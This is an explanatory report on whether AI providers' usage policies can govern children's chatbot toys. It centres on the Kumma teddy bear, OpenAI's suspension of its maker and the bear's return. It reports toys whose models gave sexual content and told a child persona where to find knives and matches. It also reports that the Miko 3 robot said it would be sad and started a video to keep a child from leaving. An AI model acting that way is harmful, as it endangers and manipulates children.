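# Whether AI model providers' usage policies can govern children's products when their makers can change provider

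## Chatbot toys, model providers and the Kumma case

A chatbot toy is a doll, stuffed animal or small robot that talks with a child, using a large language model to compose its replies. Mattel's Hello Barbie, an earlier talking toy from 2015, had a microphone and an internet connection, but its replies came from a database of lines that writers had composed in advance. A language model composes a new reply to whatever the child says, so nobody at the toy company has read it before the child hears it.

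Toy companies usually rent access to a foundation model, a large AI model trained for general use, on which many different products run. The company that develops the model and offers access to it, such as OpenAI, Google or the French company Mistral, is the provider. The company that builds the model into a product and offers that product to the public, in this case the toy maker, is the deployer. The provider's usage policy sets contractual rules on what customers may use the model for, and its main sanction is suspension, which means withdrawing the deployer's access. A suspended deployer can look for another model, however, and the toy may look the same afterwards. How far a usage policy can protect children therefore depends a good deal on what happens after a suspension. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company that sells a talking teddy bear called Kumma, and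 the bear was back on sale within two weeks.

### From the microphone to the voice

Chatbot toys differ in when they record. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) found that each of the three toys they could test did this differently. With Kumma, the child holds down a button in the bear's paw while speaking. Miko 3, a small robot on wheels with a screen for a face, waits for the words "Hey Miko" or "Hello Miko" and keeps recording for ten seconds after the speaker stops. Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, records everything nearby for as long as it is on.

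Speech-recognition software then turns the recording into text, often away from the toy and sometimes at yet another company. Curio, for example, uses an outside speech-to-text service. Transcription errors can affect the toy's reply. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game for players of 17 and over, and answered a request to dance by describing a move in that game.

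The text goes to the deployer's server, where the deployer's software selects what to pass on. The software adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. For a toy, these might set its name, its manner of speaking, the child's age and subjects to avoid. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the server also has to send the earlier part of the conversation each time for the toy to follow it. The Miko 3 robot carried over very little. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and then asked what his favourite colour was, it had no answer.

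The server sends all this to the provider through an API, the interface through which a deployer's software sends text to a model and receives text replies. The provider receives only the text, so it does not see the plush bear or the age label on its box.

A filter may check the reply before the toy speaks it, or check the child's words before the model receives them. Some filters are simple lists, such as the one in Miko's app that lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases. Others are AI models. Murray and colleagues cite a Google case study that seems to imply that Google's Gemini model helps provide guardrails for Miko's products. OpenAI told the researchers that it offers companies some tools for detecting harmful content, but the researchers could not establish whether companies have to use those tools, or do use them. Finally, speech software turns the approved text into a voice,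 and the toy's speaker plays it.

A safeguard, meaning any measure intended to stop harmful output, can be applied at several of these points. The provider trains the model to decline certain requests. The deployer writes the system prompt and chooses the filter. The deployer also chooses which model its server calls, and can switch models there without modifying the toys already in children's homes.

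A model change replaces the model in a product with another version or another provider's model. To make one, the deployer can open an account with a second provider or use a gateway, a service that gives access to many providers' models through one interface. It can also download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run. Requests to a downloaded model do not pass through its developer's API, so the developer cannot cut off access.

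Many deployers sell through another party, a marketplace, which is a shop or platform where the public buys products. Amazon is the largest marketplace in this field. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that the company began removing many AI toys in December 2026 and announced strict controls on future ones. Marketplaces played little part in the Kumma case because FoloToy sold the bear from its own website.

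### Four toys in November 2025

The Kumma case began with a product test by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group that has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades. For the 2025 report, published on 13 November, the group bought four toys with chatbots in them. Murray and colleagues examined the toys for inappropriate content, features that encourage long use, privacy and parental controls, but the fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested.

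For the content tests, the researchers asked the toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and about sex, illegal drugs and violence. They asked about sex, drugs and violence both early in a conversation and during longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour. For toys with an age setting, they reported results with the user's age set to five.

| Toy | Maker's age range and price | Questions about dangerous objects | Sex, drugs and violence in longer conversations |
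|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Curio) | 3 to 12, $99 | Deflected most; gave a place to find plastic bags | Kept clear limits |
| Miko 3 (Miko) | 5 to 10, $199 | Deflected most; gave places to find plastic bags and matches | Held no thread beyond a few prompts |
| Kumma (FoloToy) | None given, $99 | Gave places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed a wide range of sexual topics in explicit detail |
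| Robot MINI (Little Learners) | None given, $97 | No result | No result |

The toys differed most in long conversations. Early in a conversation, all three tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs or refer the user to an adult, although Kumma usually gave some information first. Asked what cocaine is, it explained that cocaine is a harmful drug and then suggested a more cheerful subject. Kumma became less restrained in longer conversations. After chatting with it about a children's cartoon and about dates, a researcher introduced one sexual term. Kumma explained the term, listed varieties and asked what the user would most like to try. In other conversations, it raised sexual scenarios that no researcher had mentioned.

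In an August 2025 statement, which Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. After the toy tests, the company told Fox Business that it had made significant progress on this problem with GPT-5, the successor to the model in the bear (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*).

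Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default, but FoloToy also operated a web portal where the bear's owner could choose a different model. The sexual content came from GPT-4o, while the researchers obtained step-by-step instructions for lighting a match after selecting Mistral Large, from Mistral. A parent could therefore change which provider's usage policy applied to the bear, probably without having read either policy.

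The testers were adults who deliberately steered the conversations, and they concede that a young child would be unlikely to use their words. They also note that the toys gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, and they present the replies as a sample. The tests therefore show that Kumma could produce this material under fairly light prompting, but not how often it would do so with a child. This also makes it hard to compare them precisely with a later test that has a better result.

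Some findings concerned pressure to keep playing, parental oversight and privacy more than forbidden content. Miko 3 at times discouraged the user from leaving. When one researcher asked how it would feel if he left, it answered that it would be very sad. When another said she wanted to play with her friends, it started a music video. Its app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the toy for over an hour. Curio gave parents full transcripts of conversations, Miko gave summaries, and FoloToy gave neither. Murray and colleagues could find no fine print from FoloToy on what data the bear collected or who received it. Curio listed four companies that might hold a child's information, including OpenAI.

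Before publication, the group asked OpenAI for its position on toys that use its models. OpenAI replied that its usage policies require companies to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate content, and that it monitors activity on its services for violations.

### Suspension, return and retests

On Friday 14 November 2025, one day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as Landymore reported for the technology site Futurism in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. In a fuller statement, quoted by Veltman (2025) in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, OpenAI cited its ban on any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, and said its policies apply to every developer who uses the API. OpenAI did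 not disclose the terms of the suspension, including whether and how FoloToy could regain access.

FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then paused sales of all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range. It later described the pause as voluntary in *Building AI Toys for Families*: "This was not a regulatory requirement. It was a choice." No regulator required the pause, but it coincided with the loss of Kumma's default model and with worldwide press coverage, and an outsider cannot tell which of these most influenced the decision.

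On Monday 24 November FoloToy announced that it was selling Kumma and its other toys again, after what it called a full week of review, testing and reinforcement of its safety modules. R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, told Landymore for *Bear Market* that a week seemed "on the short side", but that it mattered more whether the products performed better than before.

Two reports from that week differ on which AI the bear now used. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, looked at FoloToy's web portal and found GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Instant, then OpenAI's newest models, among the options. He inferred that the suspension seemed to be over and that the safety overhaul had largely consisted of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. Neither company replied when he asked whether OpenAI had restored access. The news agency AFP checked FoloToy's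 website on 27 November and reported, in *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, that according to the site the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

The two observations can both be right, because a toy can use one model by default and offer others in a menu, as Kumma had done from the start. A menu label is also weak evidence that the toy uses the named model. AFP's finding has a similar weakness because it also relies on what FoloToy wrote, in this case on its site, and it covers only the platform, not the model.

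PIRG tested the bear again within weeks. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, from 12 December 2025, reports that Kumma no longer taught children to light matches or explained sexual practices. FoloToy quotes PIRG's phrase "better behaved" and calls it meaningful external validation. The company attributes the improvement to stricter content rules, tighter limits on topics and updated safeguards in its "cloud-based control layer", which the toy's owners cannot alter. It adds that its toys do not rely on any single model provider by default, so system-level rules govern safety whichever model is used.

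The retest did not fully clear the bear. *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives*, another article from that month, quotes PIRG's December finding that four toys, including Kumma, had all said where to find dangerous objects such as plastic bags, matches and knives. For Kumma, this may repeat the November result or describe the bear after its audit. Either way, "better behaved" means better than the bear's own very poor earlier performance.

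For another report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, published in March 2026, PIRG asked OpenAI about FoloToy, which was still advertising GPT-5.1. OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked, according to Landymore in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. If that is true, it was wrong to infer in November that OpenAI had relented, or to think that an authorised move to GPT-5.1 had made the bear safer.

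Landymore reports several possible explanations for the mismatch. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not use. It may have opened a new account under another name, which looked easy when PIRG tried the sign-up process. Or it may have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in which case the label "GPT-5.1" was wrong, because OpenAI offers GPT-5.1 only as a hosted service. Another possibility is that FoloToy used a gateway, so its requests reached OpenAI under the gateway's account rather than its own. Nobody has published evidence showing which explanation is correct.

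PIRG ran the latest test in November 2026, on seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, which it had failed to do a year before. Two other toys failed much as Kumma once had. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, produced a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first failure, but PIRG judged that whatever fix the company had made was insufficient.

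As far as two rounds of testing can show, Kumma has improved, and the improvement has lasted a year. The Alilo result suggests that bad publicity and a promised review do not reliably produce such an improvement. The comparison cannot show that OpenAI's suspension made the difference, because the two companies differ in many other ways and it is not public whether any provider ever suspended Alilo. If OpenAI's account of March 2026 is right, the bear improved while its maker had no authorised access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's policy may have prompted the improvement but no longer governed the product.

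Several facts that would settle the matter are missing. FoloToy has not made clear which model Kumma now uses by default, or whether the bear that PIRG tested in December 2025 ran on the same model as the one it tested in November 2026. It is also unclear whether, after 14 November 2025, requests from bears already in people's homes went to a different model, failed, or continued to reach OpenAI by some other route. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its monitoring had flagged FoloToy's traffic before PIRG published. No one outside FoloToy can separate the effect of its new filters and rules from the effect of a new model, because both may have been introduced within the same ten days.

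### Four conditions for a usage policy to govern a product

A usage policy governs a product only if it shapes how the product behaves while on sale, even when the deployer would prefer otherwise. Four conditions must hold for this to happen.

The policy must contain a rule that covers the product. OpenAI's ban on sexualising or endangering minors plainly covered a teddy bear that discussed sex. Such a rule may not cover other behaviour, such as a robot begging a child not to leave. A rule about children's products is also open to dispute when a toy is not sold only for children. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma, and its website called the bear "the perfect friend for both kids and adults", as CNN noted in *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*. A rule about harm to minors avoids that dispute, but the provider then has to know that a minor is listening.

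The provider must be able to detect a breach. OpenAI has said publicly that it monitors its API, but the suspension followed a test by an outside consumer group that had bought the toy and talked to it for up to an hour. Sanctions that depend on such tests will miss most toys. PIRG tested five toys for its December 2025 report and seven for its November 2026 report. That same November, campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone.

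Losing access must cost the deployer more than complying. Let *c* be the cost of compliance, including filters, testing and features given up, and let *L* be the cost of a suspension. *L* is mainly the switching cost, which is everything a deployer spends or loses by moving to another provider, including sales missed in the meantime. If the provider catches every breach, a deployer that looks only at money will comply when *L* is greater than *c*. If the provider catches a breach only with probability *p*, the deployer will comply when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. At a detection rate of one in ten, *L* must therefore be more than ten times *c*. FoloToy lost about ten days of sales across its range at the start of the Christmas season and had to pay for an audit, but it has published no figure for either. The headlines would have caused some of that loss even if OpenAI had done nothing,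 so the provider's own contribution to *L* is smaller than the episode suggests.

Finally, the toy maker must have no replacement available with weaker rules. This requirement is separate from the cost of switching, because a provider can't enforce its rules on a deployer that has left, however much the move cost. If every available provider had the same rule and enforced it equally, a suspended toy maker would have to fix its toy whichever provider it chose, and switching would not harm children. Owners of FoloToy's toys could already select a Mistral model before the suspension, and thirteen days after it the company's website named Coze as the supplier. The effect of that move on children depends on ByteDance's rules for Coze and how strictly it enforces them. If FoloToy had run an open-weight model on its own server, no model supplier could have cut it off.

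## What usage policies require of products for children

Providers either ban products for minors, permit them on conditions, or set no rule about such products but prohibit any use of the model that harms a minor.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March 2026, prohibits developers from using the Gemini API in a website, app or other service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) had nearly the same wording in February 2024, so Google did not write the clause in response to the Kumma case.

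Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allows products for minors under certain conditions. Its undated *Guidelines for Organizations Serving Minors* tell organisations to add safety features suited to their product, and suggest age verification, content filtering, monitoring and guidance for young users. Organisations must also obey child-safety and privacy law, display a statement of compliance on their website or somewhere similar, and tell users that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt, which organisations should combine with their own measures.

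It is unclear how much of this is compulsory. The guidelines mostly use the word "should", and they give examples of safety features without setting a minimum. Yet Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* describes the same measures as safeguards that the company "requires". A toy maker with a word filter and no age check cannot tell from the text whether it has done enough.

OpenAI lets developers make products for minors without applying for permission, but its *Usage policies* (2026), in the current version from 20 November 2026, prohibit certain harms. Developers may not use the models to sexualise or endanger anyone under 18, or to expose minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content. Nor may they promote unhealthy dieting, dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods to minors, shame them for their bodies, or offer them sexual or violent roleplay. OpenAI describes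 its changes to the rules on children as clarifications in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

These rules may cover a toy that tells a five-year-old where to find knives, depending on how broadly OpenAI interprets "endanger". A robot that pleads with a child to stay might break a separate rule against exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but its maker could argue that acting sad when a child leaves is not exploitation.

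OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also instructs developers to follow the company's Under-18 guidance if their application serves minors. This brings OpenAI closer to allowing children's products on conditions, although its usage policy does not mention the guidance and much of the rest of the page consists of recommendations.

OpenAI's usage policy, Anthropic's guidelines and Google's API terms do not require deployers to retest a toy after a model change. The closest thing to such a requirement is a suggestion in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* that riskier products undergo a risk assessment before launch and "whenever high-risk features change". Its examples are products with features such as livestreaming, image editing and private connections.

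### The wider field, and the 2024 survey

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has one set of terms for consumers and another for businesses. The consumer terms ban users under 13, but the business terms lack that language, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a simplified copy of an NBC News story from March 2026.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), the broadest comparison of these policies, covers those of 30 developers as of April 2024. Klyman compiled a list of 127 prohibited uses from the policies, then marked which ones each policy explicitly named. Only 21 policies named child harm or child sexual abuse material, fewer than the 26 that named misinformation. All 30 prohibited unlawful content, which would cover abuse material wherever it is illegal. But that ban would rarely cover a toy telling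 a child where to find matches, because the answer is usually lawful.

The table compares the rules of eight providers. The entries for April 2024 come from Klyman.

| Provider | Terms | Date | Rule that bears on children's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini API terms | March 2026 | Ban on products directed at under-18s or likely to reach them |
| Anthropic | Guidelines for organisations serving minors | Undated | Permission on conditions |
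| OpenAI | Usage policies | November 2026 | General ban on harming minors; separate guidance for products that serve them |
| xAI | Business terms | Reported March 2026 | No under-13 ban like the one for consumers |
| Meta | Llama 2 licence | April 2024 | General list of 44 prohibited uses |
| Mistral | API and chatbot terms | April 2024 | General list of 38 prohibited uses |
| DeepSeek | Terms of use | April 2024 | General prohibitions, including some types of sexual content |
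| Alibaba | Licence for Qwen-VL, an open-weight model | April 2024 | No list of prohibited uses; restrictions on firms with over 100 million users |

The number of prohibited uses is a poor guide to how well a policy protects children. Meta and Mistral had two of the longest lists among developers of open-weight models, but the only sexual content they prohibited related to prostitution or sexual violence. A rule that narrow would not cover a teddy bear that talks explicitly about sex, so a provider would have to rely on a separate clause about children or illegal content.

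Some policies have changed considerably since the survey. In April 2024, only Character.AI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral explicitly prohibited content that promotes eating disorders. OpenAI now prohibits it for users of any age and has a further rule for minors on unhealthy dieting. The 2024 entries may therefore understate what Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba require today.

Klyman did not survey ByteDance, the owner of Coze, so his results cannot show whether Kumma moved to a provider with weaker rules.

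### Why a child may use the toy but not the chatbot

Most providers bar young children from their own chatbots. Landymore reports that the minimum age is 13 at OpenAI, Meta and xAI and 18 at Anthropic. Synnistry's *The Most Popular AI Toys Aren’t Made for Kids* reports that DeepSeek also excludes children under 13. A five-year-old talking to Kumma does not break these limits, because they are part of the provider's contract with people who use its chatbot directly, and the child has no such contract. The toy maker has accepted a separate contract for developers, which may set no age limit for the people who use the maker's products.

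There is also a practical argument for treating general chatbots and children's products differently. A toy maker can confine its product to stories and games, add a filter for young children and ask parents for consent, while a general chatbot will discuss almost anything with whoever opens it. An Anthropic spokesperson told NBC News that the company sets its limit at 18 because young people face a higher risk of bad outcomes when they talk to chatbots, and that developers must provide age-appropriate guardrails.

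PIRG objects that this leaves the hardest work to companies that nobody has vetted. R.J. Cross told Landymore that it makes no sense for AI companies without child-safe chatbots of their own to let "anyone with a credit card" build a children's product on the same technology. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a child advocacy group, complained to NBC News that AI companies and toy makers were disputing who was responsible.

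The providers reply that deployers know their own products best. Anthropic tells developers they are "best positioned to address risks specific to" their deployment because they control the product's design, its users and the content that passes through it. OpenAI makes the same argument in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

The reply is right that the deployer knows things the provider does not, such as that the text comes from a plush bear for three-year-olds, but knowing the audience does not make a toy company good at controlling a language model. In the same announcement, OpenAI concedes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long conversations. FoloToy could have shortened Kumma's conversations or filtered its replies, but it could not have retrained the model.

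The providers' argument therefore supports dividing the work between provider and deployer, but it does not justify a provider's not knowing which customers make toys. Much of Cross's complaint is about that ignorance. She told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who had said they planned a product for children. OpenAI could once have compiled such a list, because it required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring.

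### Google's ban and its cloud customers

Google's ban is hard to reconcile with its publicity about the robot maker Miko. *Miko.ai*, a Google Cloud customer story, reports that the cloud service halved the company's infrastructure costs and tripled the load it could handle. The story says Miko uses "Proprietary AI and Google Cloud infrastructure", which could mean that Google supplies only the servers. If the ban applied to Miko, even using Gemini for guardrails, as PIRG had inferred the company did, would probably break it, because the clause covers any use of the service "as part of" a product for minors.

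Whether the ban applies depends on how Miko buys access to Gemini. Google offers it through the Gemini API and through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), a Google Cloud service. The Gemini API terms exclude "direct use of any Google Cloud Platform service". Cloud customers have a separate agreement, and Google's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* apply the cloud rules to preview versions of Gemini.

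The API ban therefore does not by itself bind a toy maker that buys Gemini through the cloud platform. An age limit for that customer would have to come from the cloud agreement or a separate contract negotiated with Google. On Google's cloud forum, a developer called masachika asked whether the age restrictions also applied through Vertex AI. Another user answered that they applied no matter how a developer accessed the API. This is weak evidence because it conflicts with the exclusion in the API terms and does not cite the cloud agreement.

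The distinction also affects how to read PIRG's March 2026 findings. PIRG found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini, and NBC News described them as apparent direct violations of Google's terms. For any of the five that used the cloud platform, the API clause would not determine whether the toy violated those terms. The sellers' claims were also unreliable, since some toys in the wider sample carried misspelled names of OpenAI products or were said to use both companies' systems. Google did not reply to NBC's request for comment.

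### A contract that only the provider can enforce

A usage policy binds a toy maker because the toy maker has agreed to it. Klyman explains that model developers make their restrictions legally binding by including them in the terms of service or, for a model that anyone can download, in a copyright licence. The agreement is between two companies, and the provider decides whether to enforce it.

OpenAI warns that customers who break its rules may lose access or face other penalties, and lets them appeal. Anthropic promises periodic audits. If an organisation has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them. Suspension or termination may follow if the organisation refuses or the violations continue. A toy maker that ignored the conditions but produced few detectable violations might therefore never face a penalty.

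The provider can also relax its own rules. OpenAI may grant partners exceptions to some restrictions, case by case and under written terms. Klyman notes that commercial customers may have individual contracts that are not public. He also cites reports that OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier. A parent who reads the published policy therefore cannot be sure that it matches the contract for a particular toy.

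Parents are not parties to that contract and ordinarily cannot enforce it. They can report misuse to the provider, as OpenAI invites people to do, but the policy gives them no right to an investigation or to learn its result. A family seeking compensation would have to rely on other law, such as product safety or injury law. Klyman argues that usage policies shift responsibility away from the model's developer. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require the company using the model to indemnify Meta against claims by third parties, so if a family sued Meta over a toy, the toy maker might have to pay.

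A usage policy is a public statement of what the provider considers unacceptable, but it does not give a regulator any power to end a toy maker's access. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the models, but Klyman points out that the act does not oblige providers to enforce them. China's interim rules of July 2023 go further and require providers of generative AI services to act against users who engage in illegal activities, by warning them, limiting functions or suspending service. This duty concerns illegal conduct, which is a much narrower category than content unsuitable for a five-year-old.

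Some policies may also hinder the outside tests that reveal breaches. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Klyman cites research which found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their policies. A consumer group that buys a teddy bear from a shop has no developer contract to break. But PIRG had to open developer accounts in March 2026 to build simulated teddy bears on several platforms, and a provider could apply a clause like OpenAI's to that kind of test.

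### Licences for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a company's access to it and usually cannot see how the company uses it. The developer can enforce its restrictions only through the licence, in which Klyman describes two legal weaknesses. The first is that these licences rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. The second comes from a legal analysis he cites, which argues that a company that passes the model on has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and that the original developer cannot sue that user.

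Klyman still expects most companies to comply, because breaking a licence carries legal risk. That seems plausible for a large toy brand with a legal department, but less so for a small seller that could close and reopen under another name.

Other models have no use restrictions to enforce. Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B and xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that sets no limits on use. Mistral's API terms prohibited 38 uses at the time. A toy maker that lost access to Mistral's API could therefore have downloaded Mixtral and continued operating without those restrictions.

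In March 2026, OpenAI released voluntary teen safety policies for developers to use with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against written rules. The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI calls them a starting point and wrote them for teenagers, so a toy for three-year-olds would need stricter rules. They also omit the emotional pressure that PIRG observed in Miko 3. Everyone.AI, an organisation that advised OpenAI, has written a separate policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which comes closer to addressing that problem.

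Unlike a usage policy, a filter of this kind can stay in place when a toy maker changes provider. The toy maker can run the filter on its own server and use it with any model, though it has no obligation to do so.

### A toy for all ages

Suppose a company markets a talking bear as a companion for everyone, much as FoloToy marketed Kumma, and never asks how old its users are. Google's API ban would almost certainly cover the bear, because it applies to products that minors are likely to use. Labeling the bear "for adults" would not help much if it were a plush animal with a cartoon voice. The ban is broad enough that it could also rule out harmless products, such as a museum guide that school groups use.

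Anthropic's conditions apply when a product lets minors interact directly with the model, so they cover the bear once a child uses it. But the bear's maker might claim that it did not intend the bear for children, and it might never have seen the conditions. NBC News found that Anthropic's supplemental guidelines did not appear when a developer signed up as an individual instead of an organisation.

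Whether FoloToy's bear breaches OpenAI's rules depends on what it does with a minor. An explicit conversation with a child would be a breach, but the same conversation with an adult collector might be allowed. In practice, OpenAI seems to consider the likely audience, since it suspended FoloToy after tests in which adults talked to the bear.

### Access bought through a reseller

A toy maker might buy access to a model from a reseller, which holds the account with the provider and sells use of the model to others. Many gateways work this way. The provider and the toy maker each have a contract with the reseller but not with each other, so the provider's rules apply to the toy maker only if the reseller passes them on.

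Some intermediaries pass providers' policies on to their customers. IPsoft, a business software company, tells customers that policies from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere may apply to their use of its AI features, and says it is obliged to give this notice. In Google's *サービス固有の規約*, the Japanese edition of its cloud service terms, most references to the customer mean the reseller where Google has authorised resale, and a separate clause covers people who buy through a reseller.

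Giving notice of a policy is easier than enforcing it, particularly for a reseller that offers many models. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers in April 2024. Klyman compared the developers' policies across his 127 categories and found that Anthropic's agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 per cent. A cloud company would have to enforce several different policies, or apply the strictest rule in each category to every model. Klyman found little evidence that such companies had built the tools to enforce each developer's policy.

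From 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires a business that gives third parties direct access to its models (a gateway) to get approval first. The policy does not give the criteria for approval, so it is unclear whether a gateway must identify its customers who make toys. If one of those customers breaks the rules, OpenAI can either press the gateway to drop that customer or cut off the gateway and all its other customers.

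The approval rule exempts an application that merely uses OpenAI's models for its own features. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a voice module sold to toy makers with the speech software, system prompt and model already connected. If OpenAI treats the module as an application, its supplier needs no approval, and the toy brand may have no contract with OpenAI.

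## How providers detect products made for children

Google bans the use of its API in products for children, so it only needs to know that a product is for children to enforce the ban. To enforce its own policy, OpenAI also needs to know what the product generated for the children using it.

A provider can rarely tell how old a listener is from the text of a conversation. It has to learn this from the deployer, from the deployer's instructions to the model, or from somebody who has seen the toy.

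### Questions at sign-up

The deployer knows who its product is for, and the provider can ask before opening an account. PIRG's March 2026 study, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, by R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich, tested whether providers do ask. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, by da Costa, reports that the researchers applied for developer access under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which suggested what the product was.

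PIRG tried five providers, and Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than contact and payment details, such as an email address and a card number. Anthropic was the only one to ask what the testers planned to do with its models and whether they were building something for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated a teddy bear for children on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News Clone identifies the three platforms as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

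They also searched online for toys whose sellers named the model inside, and found more than two dozen.

| Provider | Asked about the product's purpose | PIRG built a simulated bear | Toys on sale that claimed to use its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Over 20 |
| Google | No | Yes | 5 |
| Anthropic | Yes, including whether it was for minors | Yes | Some, number not reported |
| xAI | No | Not reported | Some, number not reported |
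| Meta | No | Not reported | Not reported |

The three simulated bears are not equally damaging to the providers, because only Google bans such products in its API terms. OpenAI's rules did not prohibit building the bear on its platform. Anthropic may intend to give access to developers who truthfully say that their product is for minors. The important question is then what Anthropic does with that answer, which a 15-minute test cannot measure.

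OpenAI told PIRG that, after developers sign up, it acts against those it determines have broken its policies and runs classifiers "to help ensure our services are not used to harm minors". Anthropic pointed NBC to its rules for developers, while xAI and Google did not reply.

OpenAI's answer points to a limit of the study, since a sign-up test measures only what a provider asks before it grants access. The simulated bear had no children to talk to, so the test could not show whether OpenAI would have noticed "PIRG AI Toy Inc." after a month of conversations with children. To test the monitoring, PIRG would have had to send harmful conversations through the account for weeks and wait for a warning. The study also provides little evidence about big customers, who may have to describe their product when they negotiate with a provider's sales staff. Landymore notes that OpenAI allows several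 toy makers to use its models, so the company presumably knows about some of them.

Four of the five providers began monitoring accounts without knowing the most useful fact about them, which is whether the product is made for children. A provider could easily ask this at sign-up and refuse to open an account without an answer. A deployer could lie, but the provider could later suspend it for lying without first having to prove that the product had harmed a child.

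OpenAI already recommends that its own customers take a stricter approach. Under the heading "Know your customer", it advises developers to generally require the users of their products to register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces risk further. PIRG was able to become a developer with an email address and a card.

### The system prompt

Once a toy is in use, the system prompt is probably the best evidence the provider has that it is made for children. A toy maker who wants suitable replies will usually state the child's age there, so an honest one discloses the audience with every request, without filling in a form. A provider could sort its accounts by reading one system prompt from each.

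A deployer that wants to hide that its product is for children can leave their age out of the prompt. Telling the model to "use simple, cheerful language" would make a talking teddy bear behave much the same way. A company that markets its toy to everyone, as FoloToy did with its Kumma bear, may not even consider this hiding anything. Other prompts mention a young child when no child uses the product, as in an app that writes bedtime stories for parents to read aloud. In its safety advice, OpenAI recommends that developers give the model additional context, but it does not ask them to state their users' ages.

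Anthropic could identify children's products by looking for its child-safety system prompt in deployers' requests. But a toy maker would normally have that prompt only after telling Anthropic about its product.

System prompts could also help a provider recognise a suspended deployer. If FoloToy returned to OpenAI under another name, its system prompt would still describe the same bear, with the same character and the same list of forbidden subjects. Software that compares new system prompts with those of suspended accounts could find the match, even after some rewording. OpenAI advises developers to take similar steps against people who abuse their services, by banning them by username, email address and device and watching for repeat offenders who try to get around the ban. It is unclear whether OpenAI applies comparable checks to suspended toy makers.

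### Classifiers on traffic

A classifier is software, often an AI model, that sorts text into categories such as "sexual" or "harmless". It can check millions of conversations that no employee will read. The provider runs it on its own servers, so the deployer does not have to install anything or cooperate.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes one such process, for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts an organisation's requests by risk. If the organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. OpenAI may also hold back a reply while it runs more checks, and if the reply fails them, the user receives nothing.

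OpenAI designed this process mainly to stop people from obtaining hazardous information, and currently restricts or blocks individual users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. The process began with GPT-5, while Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default. The classifiers for minors that OpenAI mentioned to PIRG may be a separate system, but OpenAI's statement did not explain what they look for or how much they catch.

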